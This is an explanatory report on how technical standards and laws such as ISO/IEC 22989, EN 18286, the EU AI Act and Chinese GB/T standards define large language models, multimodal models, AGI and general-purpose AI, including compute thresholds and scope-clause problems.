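# How AI standards define large language models, multimodal models, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

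## What a definition does in a technical standard

Technical standards and laws on artificial intelligence (AI) use definitions to specify which systems they apply to. A large language model (LLM) is a model with very many parameters, trained on text, that performs many language tasks. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a weak sense, AI that performs a broad range of tasks, and a strong sense, AI that performs every task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human performance across most or all cognitive tasks.

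Engineers, standards committees and legislators define these terms in different ways. Some definitions are based on how a developer built the model, and others on how much computation was used to train it or how wide a range of work it can do. Definitions of AGI and superintelligence usually compare a system's performance with that of people. Some rules are based only on a system's purpose or the harm it could do, regardless of its technology. Whether a safety rule covers a product can therefore depend on which approach the rule uses.

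A technical standard is a document in which a committee of specialists records agreed terms, methods or requirements. Most standards that matter for AI are voluntary, but some later gain legal weight, and so do the definitions in them.

### Who writes AI standards

The main international forum for AI standards is a subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, which set up subcommittee 42 for AI in 2017. The American National Standards Institute holds the subcommittee's secretariat. National standards bodies send experts and vote on drafts. Other organisations take part as liaisons, and ISO's published list includes the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation.

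In Europe, the committee responsible is JTC 21, run jointly by CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, comes from telecommunications. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations telecommunications agency, also publish standards. ETSI, the IEEE and ITU-T are all liaisons of SC 42, ITU-T through its parent body. In the United States, NIST, a government agency, issues voluntary guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework. China's national committees write Chinese standards, and China also submits proposals to SC 42. One was a guide to risk management for generative AI, according to *Standardization Trends on Safety and Trustworthiness Technology for Advanced AI* (2024), a survey that the South Korean government helped fund.

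### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The European Union has the clearest route from voluntary document to legal effect. The European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it sends a request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI. The relevant committee then drafts the text. Under EU law, a European standard adopted on such a request is a "harmonised standard". After the standard is published, Commission staff check it against the law, which the Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a review of substance. If they approve it, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

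Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. For the EU AI Act, the European Commission locates those requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which deal with "high-risk" AI systems. The Act's high-risk category covers uses that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as those in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure.

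EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, was the first standard to be harmonised under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision.

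A company still doesn't have to follow the standard. The draft of EN 18286 says it may instead use common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, or its own technical solution. But a company that uses its own solution gets no presumption of conformity and has to demonstrate compliance itself. This is the main reason to expect companies to follow the standard voluntarily.

The law has come to depend on the standards as well. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, and a recital in the amending regulation gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the changes (European Union (2026) prints the full text). CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the work through an exceptional measure, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development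 of Standards* (2025). Under this measure, a draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. A badly defined term can therefore enter the published standard and stay there until the revision, even if a commenter spots it at the enquiry. The members of CEN and CENELEC, which cover 34 countries, must then adopt the text as a national standard "without any alteration", a rule printed on the cover of drafts such as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

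### Scope clause, defined term and requirement

Three parts of a standard together settle who has to do what. The scope clause states what the document applies to. The requirements, which use the verb "shall", state what someone has to do. The defined terms fix the meaning of the nouns in both. The catalogue entry for EN 18286, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reproduces the October 2025 draft, where all three are easy to find:

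- The scope clause limits the document to quality management systems "for organizations that provide AI systems".
- A definition explains "AI system" in words taken from the AI Act. The core of it is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
- The first requirement reads: "The provider shall establish, maintain and continually improve the quality management system".

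Part 2 of the joint ISO and IEC Directives sets out rules for drafting definitions. A definition must be able to replace its term in a sentence, and it may not contain a requirement. Additional information goes into examples or "notes to entry", which supplement the definition without changing it. oneM2M, a partnership that writes standards for connected devices, includes much the same rules in its template.

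The rule against putting requirements in definitions prevents a loophole. If a committee defined an AI system as "a system that a competent team has tested for bias", an untested system would not count as an AI system, and its maker would escape every duty in the document, including the duty to test.

Under the replacement rule, a reader can substitute a definition for its term to see whom a sentence covers. With the Act's definition substituted, the scope clause of EN 18286 covers organisations that provide machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. SC 42 defines the same term differently, which gives the clause a different scope.

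ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology*, is the shared vocabulary of AI standards. SC 42 published it in July 2022 for use "in the development of other standards". JTC 21's draft of EN 18286 takes its entries for inference, prediction, training and machine learning model from ISO/IEC 22989, but its definition of "AI system" comes from the EU AI Act. The ISO/IEC entry for "AI system" describes an "engineered system that generates outputs" such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Unlike the Act's definition, it contains no verb like "infers".

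A hypothetical small firm sells employers a program that sorts job applications. The program gives five points for a degree and two for each year of experience, and it rejects anyone who scores below twenty. A programmer wrote every rule, and no part of the program learned from data.

Under the ISO/IEC definition, the program is an AI system because someone engineered it, it produces decisions, and a human set the objective. A note to the entry says only that such a system "can use" AI techniques, and a note could not narrow the definition. The firm therefore provides an AI system and, if it wants to claim conformity, has to build and maintain a quality management system. Under the Act's definition, the firm is very probably outside the standard's scope. The program does not work out how to generate its outputs, because the programmer did that beforehand, and recital 12 of the Act excludes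 systems that run only on rules written by people. The scope clause and the requirement are the same in both readings.

Which result is better depends on what the rule is for. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things the rule was not meant for, and under-inclusive when it misses things the rule was meant for. If the rule is meant for software whose behaviour nobody wrote down and nobody can fully predict, the ISO/IEC definition is over-inclusive, because it covers the firm's rules, which anyone can read in a minute. If the rule is meant to prevent unfair hiring, the Act's definition is under-inclusive, because it leaves out a crude points table that can treat applicants as badly as a neural network can. The ISO/IEC definition is narrower than the Act's in at least one respect. It refers to objectives that humans define, while the Act also includes "implicit" objectives, which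 suits a model whose objectives came from training data.

The EN 18286 draft leaves some doubt about the job-sorting case. Following ISO/IEC 22989, it defines the noun "inference" as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", and a note to the definition counts facts and rules among the premises. A program that applies a twenty-point rule to the facts of a CV fits that definition rather well. The firm can reply that the Act requires a system to infer *how* to generate outputs, which is more than deriving one, and that the draft does not cross-reference the verb in one entry to the noun in the other. This reading is probably right, but the firm would have to pay somebody to argue for it.

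A borrowed definition can also conflict with a standard's scope clause. The draft copies the Act's definition of "provider", which includes anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market. A company that trains such a model and licenses it to others, without building a product on it, is therefore a provider. But the scope clause covers only organisations that provide AI systems, so the standard does not apply to this company even though it meets the definition. The abstract of the final version adds that the standard is "primarily intended" for organisations that market high-risk systems or put them into service, a wording that does not exclude other organisations.

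Readers need to check how a standard defines even ordinary words. In the draft of EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with regulatory requirements. In ISO 9001, the general quality management standard that many companies already follow, it also covers customers' expectations. A company can therefore have an excellent ISO 9001 system and happy customers but still lack quality as EN 18286 defines it.

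### Model, system and other basic terms

The case of the company that licenses a model depends on the distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which recurs throughout the subject. An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the working product built around one or more models, with its tools, interfaces and safeguards. GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that has run on it. A rule about systems can miss a model that nobody has yet put into a product. Some dangers arise only once a product has access to email or a bank account, and a rule about models can miss those.

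Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. ISO/IEC 22989 illustrates this with a straight line, y = θ₀ + θ₁x. Training on data sets the values of the two parameters, θ₀ and θ₁, and the result could be y = 3 + 7x. An LLM works on the same principle but has billions of parameters.

A token is a unit into which a model splits its data. In text, a token is usually a word or part of a word. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images or sound.

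Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For LLMs, engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure measures training compute and only indirectly indicates what the finished model can do.

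The 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, lacks several of these terms. SC 42 finished it four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it has an entry for AGI but none for LLMs. The rule about notes matters for the AGI entry because the definition gives the weak sense and the strong sense appears only in a note. Another standard that adopts the term therefore adopts the weak sense.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment on generative AI, defines AI model, token, foundation model and LLM. A foundation model is one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. The draft describes a token as a unit that a model "treats as semantically meaningful", although many tokens are fragments such as "ing". National bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as under development, and work on a second amendment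 had already started. The European version is planned for publication in March 2027. SC 42's work programme has many titles on generative AI, including red teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), but none mentions LLMs, AGI or superintelligence.

### A four-column comparison from 2024

With the official vocabulary incomplete, others have drawn up comparisons of their own. The South Korean survey mentioned earlier, *Standardization Trends on Safety and Trustworthiness Technology for Advanced AI*, appeared in October 2024 and reviews the work of SC 42 under nine headings. Near the beginning it sets LLMs, multimodal LLMs, AGI and superintelligence side by side. In condensed form the comparison looks like this:

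| | LLM | Multimodal LLM | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Mainly text | Several types, such as text, images and sound | All forms | All forms, plus further capabilities |
| Ability | Processes and generates language | Combines types of data into one result | Solves varied problems, learns, reasons, adapts | Predicts, solves problems creatively, exceeds human intellect |
| Autonomy | Limited | Limited | High | High |
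| Status in 2024 | In commercial use | Research and early applications | Not yet achieved | Theoretical |
| Examples | GPT-3, GPT-4 | CLIP, DALL-E | None | None |

The table is useful for planning. The survey aimed to find areas that need standards and to predict where the work would go next, and a rough order from products on sale to possibilities under discussion helps with both. Standards take years to develop. At least four years will separate the first edition of ISO/IEC 22989 from its amendment on generative AI, and a committee that starts planning only when a technology arrives will publish long after people have started using it.

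The right-hand columns also match concrete proposals later in the survey, which lists future work on safety requirements that vary with a system's autonomy, risk management for systems that improve themselves, and procedures for retiring and replacing models. A planner can use this list without knowing the exact boundary between LLMs and AGI, and a wrong guess about the future would only waste some committee time.

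A scope clause needs sharper boundaries than the table provides, because the table's columns classify systems by two separate properties. The columns for LLMs and multimodal LLMs describe what kinds of data a model handles, while those for AGI and superintelligence describe how well a system performs. A system can have any combination of these properties, so a model that works with text, images and sound and also solves a wide variety of problems "like humans", in the AGI column's wording, belongs in two columns. If one standard applied to multimodal LLMs and another to AGI, the model's developer could not tell from the table whether to follow the first, the second or both.

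Some of the table's examples fit its categories poorly. It lists GPT-4 as an LLM, although OpenAI presented GPT-4 in 2023 as a multimodal model that accepts images as well as text. It lists CLIP and DALL-E, also from OpenAI, as multimodal LLMs. Both are multimodal, but CLIP scores how well a caption matches a picture and does not write anything. DALL-E has a somewhat better claim to the label, since OpenAI built the first version as a variant of GPT-3, a language model, but it produces pictures. A developer of image generators that relied on this column could conclude that a standard for language models covered its product.

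The survey's table gives LLMs "limited" autonomy, but a model's autonomy depends heavily on the system people build around it. The same LLM can answer one question in a chat window or, with tools and permission to use them, work through a long task without anyone stepping in. ISO/IEC 22989 does not help much, because it reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or intended domain of use without outside control, a far stricter test than most people have in mind. The table also grades complexity from "medium" to "extremely high" without giving a unit.

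The most consequential slip is probably the AGI column's heading, "General-purpose artificial intelligence (AGI)", because the survey's list of acronyms treats artificial general intelligence and general-purpose AI as separate terms. The EU AI Act already has a category of general-purpose AI models, with duties attached, and the survey compares those duties with the American rules of the time. A reader who took the heading literally would find "general-purpose" AI marked as not yet achieved and could conclude that the Act's rules on it did not yet apply to anything.

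Parts of the status row are now out of date. Multimodal models have long since moved from early applications to ordinary commercial products. Whether AGI is still "not yet achieved" depends on how the term is defined, and the survey was inconsistent on this even in 2024. Its abstract describes current technologies as "approaching or surpassing artificial general intelligence", while the table lists AGI as under study. In a planning document, the next edition can correct such entries. If a standard had copied the row into its definitions, it would continue to describe multimodal models to providers as largely a matter for research until the committee revised it.

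## Defining language and multimodal models by how they are built

The simplest scope clause names a technology, such as LLMs or models that handle both text and images. This is practical because a developer knows what kind of network it trained, how many parameters the network has and what data it used, and normally keeps records of all this. An auditor can read the records before the product goes on sale, and a second auditor should reach the same conclusion about whether the document applies. Rules for electrical goods already work this way. The EU's Low Voltage Directive covers equipment designed for 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current, and a manufacturer can check the voltage in the design without first deciding how dangerous the product is.

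How a model is built is also a fairly good guide to its faults. A model trained to continue text will sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, and one that reads images may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a picture. A committee that writes tests for such faults wants its standard to cover the models that have them.

### How an LLM learns from text

Developers start with a very large body of text and split it into tokens. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks up which token actually came next and calculates a loss, a number that is low if the model gave that token a high probability. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

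L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's parameters, the sum runs over every position t from 1 to T, and p_θ is the probability the model assigned to token xₜ given the tokens before it. Suppose the text so far is "Paris is the capital of" and the next token is "France". With natural logarithms, a model that assigned "France" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 at that position, and one that assigned it 0.05 has a loss of 3.00. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

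Nobody has to label the training text, because the next token serves as the answer. The ISO/IEC draft amendment calls this self-supervised machine learning and says it works "by using implicit labels", such as part of the input. After this first stage, developers usually train the model further before release, using examples of good answers and rewards for answers that people or automatic checks approve. To write text, the finished model picks a token from its probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs again.

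Any network that outputs probabilities for the next token can be trained to minimise this loss. Most LLMs are transformers, which use self-attention to weigh each token against others in the sequence, but some use other designs.

### Adding images and sound

One way to build a multimodal model is to take a finished LLM and attach an encoder, a second network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers) like those the LLM uses internally for words. LLaVA-1.5, a research model from 2023, was built this way. Its encoder divides an image of 336 × 336 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value), which the encoder converts into a vector. A small connecting network then adjusts each vector to the length that the LLM expects. The LLM processes these 576 vectors, called image tokens,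 together with the tokens of the user's question. An audio encoder similarly converts short slices of sound into vectors.

In this design, the loss covers only the text of the answer. The model is trained to predict words from image tokens, but not to predict the image tokens themselves, so it can describe images but not generate them.

The other way is to train on mixed tokens from the start. A separate program translates each image into codes from a fixed list, and the developer trains a single model to predict the next token in sequences that contain both words and image codes. Chameleon, which Meta presented in 2024, represents a 512-by-512-pixel image as 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192. Because the model learns to predict image codes, it can produce pictures as well as text. "Natively multimodal" designs are gradually maturing, according to CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), an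 industry report from a Chinese government research institute. The term is loose, however, and some developers use it for models that learned from several kinds of data from the start but return only text.

### The LLM entry in the draft ISO/IEC amendment

Draft Amendment 1 to ISO/IEC 22989 contains the closest thing to an official international definition of an LLM, though its wording may still change before publication. An auditor could apply the definition by checking the developer's documents to see whether the model meets each part of it.

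- **"Machine learning model"** is easy. Training records show that the model learned from data, and the phrase excludes grammar programs that somebody wrote by hand.
- **"Encodes the functioning of natural language"** has no matching document. A note explains that this functioning can include grammar, semantics "or other aspects of how natural language is used". The phrase is about what the parameters contain, which nobody can look up. In practice an auditor would infer it from how well the model handles language, and the last phrase of the entry covers that already.
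- **"With a large number of parameters"** sends the auditor to a figure that the developer certainly has, but the entry gives nothing to compare it with. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was among the largest language models of 2019, and some phones now run bigger ones. A second note mentions large amounts of data and "significant compute", also without figures.
- **"Facilitates a variety of NLP tasks"** refers to natural language processing, and a product description or test results would settle it. A note gives text generation as one example beside summarisation, translation and classification. A model that only sorts texts, in several different ways, can therefore qualify without writing a sentence.

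Only the first and third phrases describe how a developer built the model, and the third gives no number. The entry does not mention next-token prediction or require a transformer. Leaving out the transformer requirement avoids a problem, because the draft has two entries for "transformer" and one of them requires both an encoder and a decoder. A cross-reference to that entry would have excluded OpenAI's GPT models, which are among the best-known LLMs but have only a decoder.

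Paraphrases easily add conditions that the text lacks. The shop summary printed with ISO/IEC's *Informationstechnik* (2025), a catalogue copy of the same draft, describes LLMs as models designed "to process and generate natural language". A buyer who relied on the summary would think a model must generate text to count as an LLM.

### Foundation models, generative systems and tokens

The entry for "foundation model" defines the term much more by what people can use the model for than by how it is built. It covers an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks "in one or more domains". One domain is enough, so a model that companies adapt to map floods, count trees and monitor crops from satellite images could qualify even if it never generates anything. According to a note, applications of foundation models "do not necessarily involve generative AI". Training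 on a large amount of data appears only in a note, as the "typical way" to build one. The entry sets no measure for "wide" or "readily".

The draft defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system", and a foundation model is a kind of AI model. Read literally, this means that a trained model is not a foundation model until it is used in an AI system. It can already be an LLM, because the LLM entry starts from "machine learning model" and doesn't require use in a system. A committee that wanted developers to test foundation models before anyone used them would have to cover such models explicitly in its own text. ISO/IEC probably didn't intend the literal reading, but it follows from the replacement rule for definitions.

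A generative AI system is an AI system based on techniques and models "that aim to generate new content". According to a note, new content includes "new ways to express pre-existing information", and the draft's explanatory text gives a question answering system as an example. Translation and summarisation presumably count too, and perhaps so does dictation software, which puts speech into writing. On that reading, a rule requiring warning labels on generated content would also apply to dictated meeting minutes.

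The draft defines "generative AI", without the word "system", as the "research and development" of generative AI systems and their methods. Under that definition, a standard for "companies that sell generative AI" would apply to companies that sell research and development, so drafters need to use "generative AI system" instead.

The entry for "token" refers to a "unit of content", which isn't restricted to text, so it covers the 576 image tokens. But developers choose the size of the unit. If LLaVA's encoder used patches 28 pixels wide, the same picture would produce 12 × 12 = 144 tokens. Two models also often split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. A company's own design choices would therefore partly determine how a limit expressed in tokens applied to it.

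The draft's new terms do not include "multimodal", although its examples of generated content include audio, video and images. The companion amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, the framework for machine learning systems, may give more technical background, since the vocabulary refers readers there for details of self-supervised learning. DIN's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), the German catalogue entry, describes the change only as adding the topic of generative AI. ISO/IEC registered Amendment 2 to the vocabulary in October 2025 and assigned it to the working group on foundational standards, but the registration does not give the amendment's subject.

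### Definitions in China and elsewhere

China's national standards use a broader term, 大模型 or "large model", which is not limited to language. GB/T 45288.1, the first part of a series that appeared in February 2025, defines a large model as a deep learning model that generalises to some degree and copes with complex tasks, with an elaborate computing architecture and a large volume of training data behind it. The Internet Society of China's *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求* (2025), a standard for AI models in public administration, reproduces this definition.

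Unlike the ISO/IEC draft, the Chinese entry gives a rough minimum size. According to a note, the parameter count depends on a model's function and modality and is generally at least 100 million. The word "generally" allows exceptions. The threshold is low enough that Google's BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, would meet it, though few people would call that model large today.

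The same note gives what looks like a mathematical test. For a large model that has converged, meaning that further training brings little improvement, the logarithm of the parameter count N is proportional to the logarithm of the amount of training data D (log N = k log D, or N = Dᵏ). If k is constant, each amount of data corresponds to one model size. Meta trained the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens each, so the rule cannot fit both. At least one of them may not have converged, but the note gives auditors no way to test for convergence.

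The Internet Society's standard adds its own term, the "government large model", and its definition requires such a model to have strong semantic analysis, information processing and prediction abilities. A city that bought a weak model could therefore argue that it had not bought a government large model, which is the kind of loophole that the ISO drafting rules try to prevent.

The standard describes a multimodal model as one that involves two or more modalities, and notes that most current models link only two, such as text with images or text with speech. This explanation appears in the requirements, not in the chapter of defined terms. A formal national definition was to follow in Part 5 of the GB/T 45288 series, which the standards authority had planned but not yet published when Part 2 came out in February 2025.

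Researchers often define LLMs more narrowly than either standards body. In a survey, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe LLMs as neural-network language models, usually with billions of weights or more, that are trained on large amounts of unlabelled text through self-supervised or semi-supervised learning. This definition comes closest to relying only on how a model is built. An auditor could check nearly all of it from training records, although the word "usually" again lets smaller models qualify.

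The IEEE and ITU-T have mostly worked on particular applications. IEEE's *Standard for Multimodal Deep Learning Models for Urban Underground Space*, a project approved in September 2024, will define terms for such models. IEEE's *Standard for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Terminology and Data Formats* is meant to provide a general vocabulary. In January 2026, Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced that ITU-T had approved what the company called an international standard for multimodal large models. The standard's title is narrower, referring to systems that use multimodal generative AI for "multi view conversion". In the United States, NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI defines the term using a presidential order, since revoked, which described models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate synthetic content, a description that fits both LLMs and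 image generators.

A model that recognises objects in photographs and has 300 million parameters can be a 大模型 ("large model") under the Chinese standard, but it is not an LLM under the ISO/IEC draft. An exporter who translated 大模型 as "LLM" would wrongly conclude that the Chinese standard did not apply to its image software.

### Input and output are separate questions

The definition of a multimodal model as one that "involves two or more modalities" covers very different products, including models that take a photograph and return text, models that generate a photograph from a sentence, and models that transcribe sound into text. These models carry different safety risks. Hidden instructions in a picture threaten models that accept images as input, while models that generate images can produce forged photographs. The European Commission's guidance on general-purpose AI models considers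 both training compute and what a model can generate.

*多模态大模型边缘部署与推理加速技术综述* (Chen and Shu, 2026), a survey of multimodal models that run on phones and other local devices, lists input and output modalities in separate columns of a table. The seven earliest models in the table, from December 2023 to March 2024, all accept images but return only text. Google's Gemini Nano, one of the seven, also accepts sound and video.

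The Standardization Administration of China's testing standard, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), is Part 2 of the series and sorts models by the kinds of data they support. Text, image and audio models are single-modal, while the four multimodal types combine image and text, text and audio, image and audio, or all three. The standard tests understanding and generation separately, and divides the tests for each type of model into basic and enhanced. For an image-and-text model, describing a picture is a basic test and producing one is an enhanced test, so a model that can read images but not produce them can pass as multimodal.

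A pure image generator fits poorly into this scheme. Because it handles text and images, it counts as an image-and-text model, and the basic tests for that type include machine translation and conversation over several turns. It would fail those. Testers may run the enhanced tests, which include image generation, only on models that have passed the basic ones, so they would never test what it was built to do. Classing it as an image model doesn't help, because the tests for that type cover only recognising what is in a picture.

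Under the standard, not all words count as text. Putting a category label on an image is a single-modal task, while describing the image in a sentence is multimodal, although both turn a picture into words. This convention is reasonable for testers, but a company could not have worked it out from the phrase "two or more modalities".

### Hard cases

Four models show how far the definitions of "LLM" and "large model" diverge.

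| Model | ISO/IEC draft: LLM | GB/T 45288.1: large model | Qin and colleagues: LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110 million parameters, fills gaps in text | Yes, if 110 million is "large" | Probably | Doubtful, far below "billions" |
| Cobra, 2.8 billion parameters, not built on a transformer | Yes, if 2.8 billion is "large" | Yes | Yes for its language part |
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters, writes by diffusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
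| GPT-5, accepts images as well as text | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the description mentions only text |

Small language models complicate any definition that includes the word "large", and a numerical threshold only partly solves the problem because parameters can be counted in different ways. Chen and Shu list models from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, and a note to their table distinguishes three figures: total parameters; active parameters, for "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token; and an equivalent figure for how much memory the model needs. A model with 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones would be above a 10-billion threshold by the first count and below it by the second, so a standard would have to specify which to use.

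BERT is an encoder-only model. Its developers hid some of the words in a text and trained it to recover them from the words on both sides, so it is good at classifying and searching text but poor at writing it. A definition based on next-token prediction would exclude BERT, while the ISO/IEC entry probably includes it. Which definition is better depends again on the purpose of the rule, since an encoder can rank job applicants unfairly but is of little use for generating fake reviews in bulk.

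LLaDA, which researchers in China released in 2025, is harder to fit into a definition of LLMs based on training objective. It starts with an answer in which every token is blank and fills in the blanks over several steps, in no fixed order. Users would find it an ordinary chatbot, with much the same faults, but a standard limited to models that predict the next token would exclude it. Under the ISO/IEC draft, LLaDA can be both a diffusion model and an LLM, because the entry for diffusion models mentions images as a frequent use but doesn't exclude text. Definitions based on network design can have the same problem. Cobra pairs an image encoder with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, so a definition that required a transformer would exclude it.

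Researchers use different names for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. In *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested how well models reason about images and text together. They ranked GPT-5 in its thinking mode first, with a score of 91, and gave Claude 4 Opus 83. They called all of these models LLMs in the title. The same six researchers and two others later tested 28 models that process images and called them "multimodal large models" in *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告（2026）* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Both names are accurate. If a committee wrote separate standards for LLMs and multimodal models, assuming each product belonged to only one group, the developers of nearly all leading models would have to follow both.

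### What defenders can answer

Much of this criticism is about labels, which a defender of construction-based definitions can drop while still describing how models are built. Chen and Shu's table records each model's inputs and outputs, the language model it contains and its parameter count. A scope clause could use similar facts, for example by covering machine learning models that accept images, return text and have more than one billion parameters in total. That clause would include Cobra and exclude BERT without requiring anyone to decide whether either is an LLM.

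The lack of a numerical threshold in the ISO/IEC entry is also easier to defend in a vocabulary than in a rule. Many standards will borrow the entry for purposes that need different thresholds, and each can set its own in its scope clause. Because the entry doesn't mention transformers, it can more easily cover new designs. Vague wording does harm mainly when a committee copies it into a scope clause without adding detail.

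Two difficulties remain. First, only people with access to a developer's records can check how a model was built. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or architecture when it introduced the model in 2023, so an auditor with a right of access could check them, but a customer or a rival could not. Second, a description of how a model was built can leave out most of what matters about it. Two transformers with 8 billion parameters, both trained on text, can differ enormously in ability if one learned from a hundred times as much data and was then trained at length on mathematics and code. The Chinese series deals with this by using modality only to select the tests. Testers then need at least 200 items for each ability, and they run the tests three times and average the results. If a standard places its heaviest duties on the most powerful models, the definition itself should include a measure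 of either what a model can do or the resources used to build it.

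## Defining general-purpose and frontier models by generality and training compute

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all base legal duties for AI on how much computation was used to train it. None of their laws limits these duties to a particular network design. The EU and the two American states also consider whether a model is general, meaning it can do many different kinds of tasks.

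The argument for covering general models is that many products can depend on the same one. A single model may run inside a customer-service chatbot, a coding tool and a program that summarises medical notes. A fault in the model affects all of them, and usually only its developer can fix it, because the firms selling the products can't inspect its training data or retrain it. Training cost matters because most models are small, and a law that imposed the same duties on every model would be too strict for a student project or too lenient for a model that cost a hundred million dollars.

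### The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It must also be a model that other companies can build into a variety of systems. The article mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, but only after the words "including where", so a model trained in another way can qualify. The definition applies whether the developer offers the model as a download or as an online service. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

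The article gives no measure of "significant", "competently" or "wide". Under the rough size guideline in Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as general. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding.

A provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", a category explained below. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers whose models were on the market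 before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The 10²³ FLOP test and its exceptions

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test that a company can apply to its own records. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. In July 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10²³ FLOP.

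The Commission considered it impossible to list every ability that a general model must have. It chose training compute because this combines model size and the amount of data in one number, and because providers can estimate it fairly easily. It based the requirement about outputs on the claim that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality gives them such a wide range of abilities. The test has no requirement about inputs, so a model that reads photographs and answers in text must meet the same criteria as a text-only LLM.

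The test is only indicative. A model that passes it but, exceptionally, lacks generality is not a general-purpose AI model, and a model that fails it can still be one if it is general enough. The European Commission gives nine examples of models outside the category. In three of them the numerical test and the definition agree:

- a text model trained with 10²² FLOP that cannot perform a wide range of tasks
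- a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to play chess or video games
- a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to simulate weather or physical systems

The other six models are trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and, in the Commission's reading, pass the numerical test. They transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged images, compose songs or produce sound effects. The Commission excludes any of them that can do only a narrow set of tasks. It is puzzling that the two image models pass the test, because they alter existing images rather than generate images from text and so should fail it.

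Because there are so many exceptions, difficult cases still depend on the definition's wording. OpenAI's speech model Whisper transcribes recordings, translates them into English and identifies the language spoken. A developer that trained a similar model with 10²⁴ FLOP would have to argue that three related tasks are still narrow, and the guidelines contain no number that would settle the question. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these rules, and it will follow its guidelines when it does.

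### Working out training compute

A rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in a standard transformer. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

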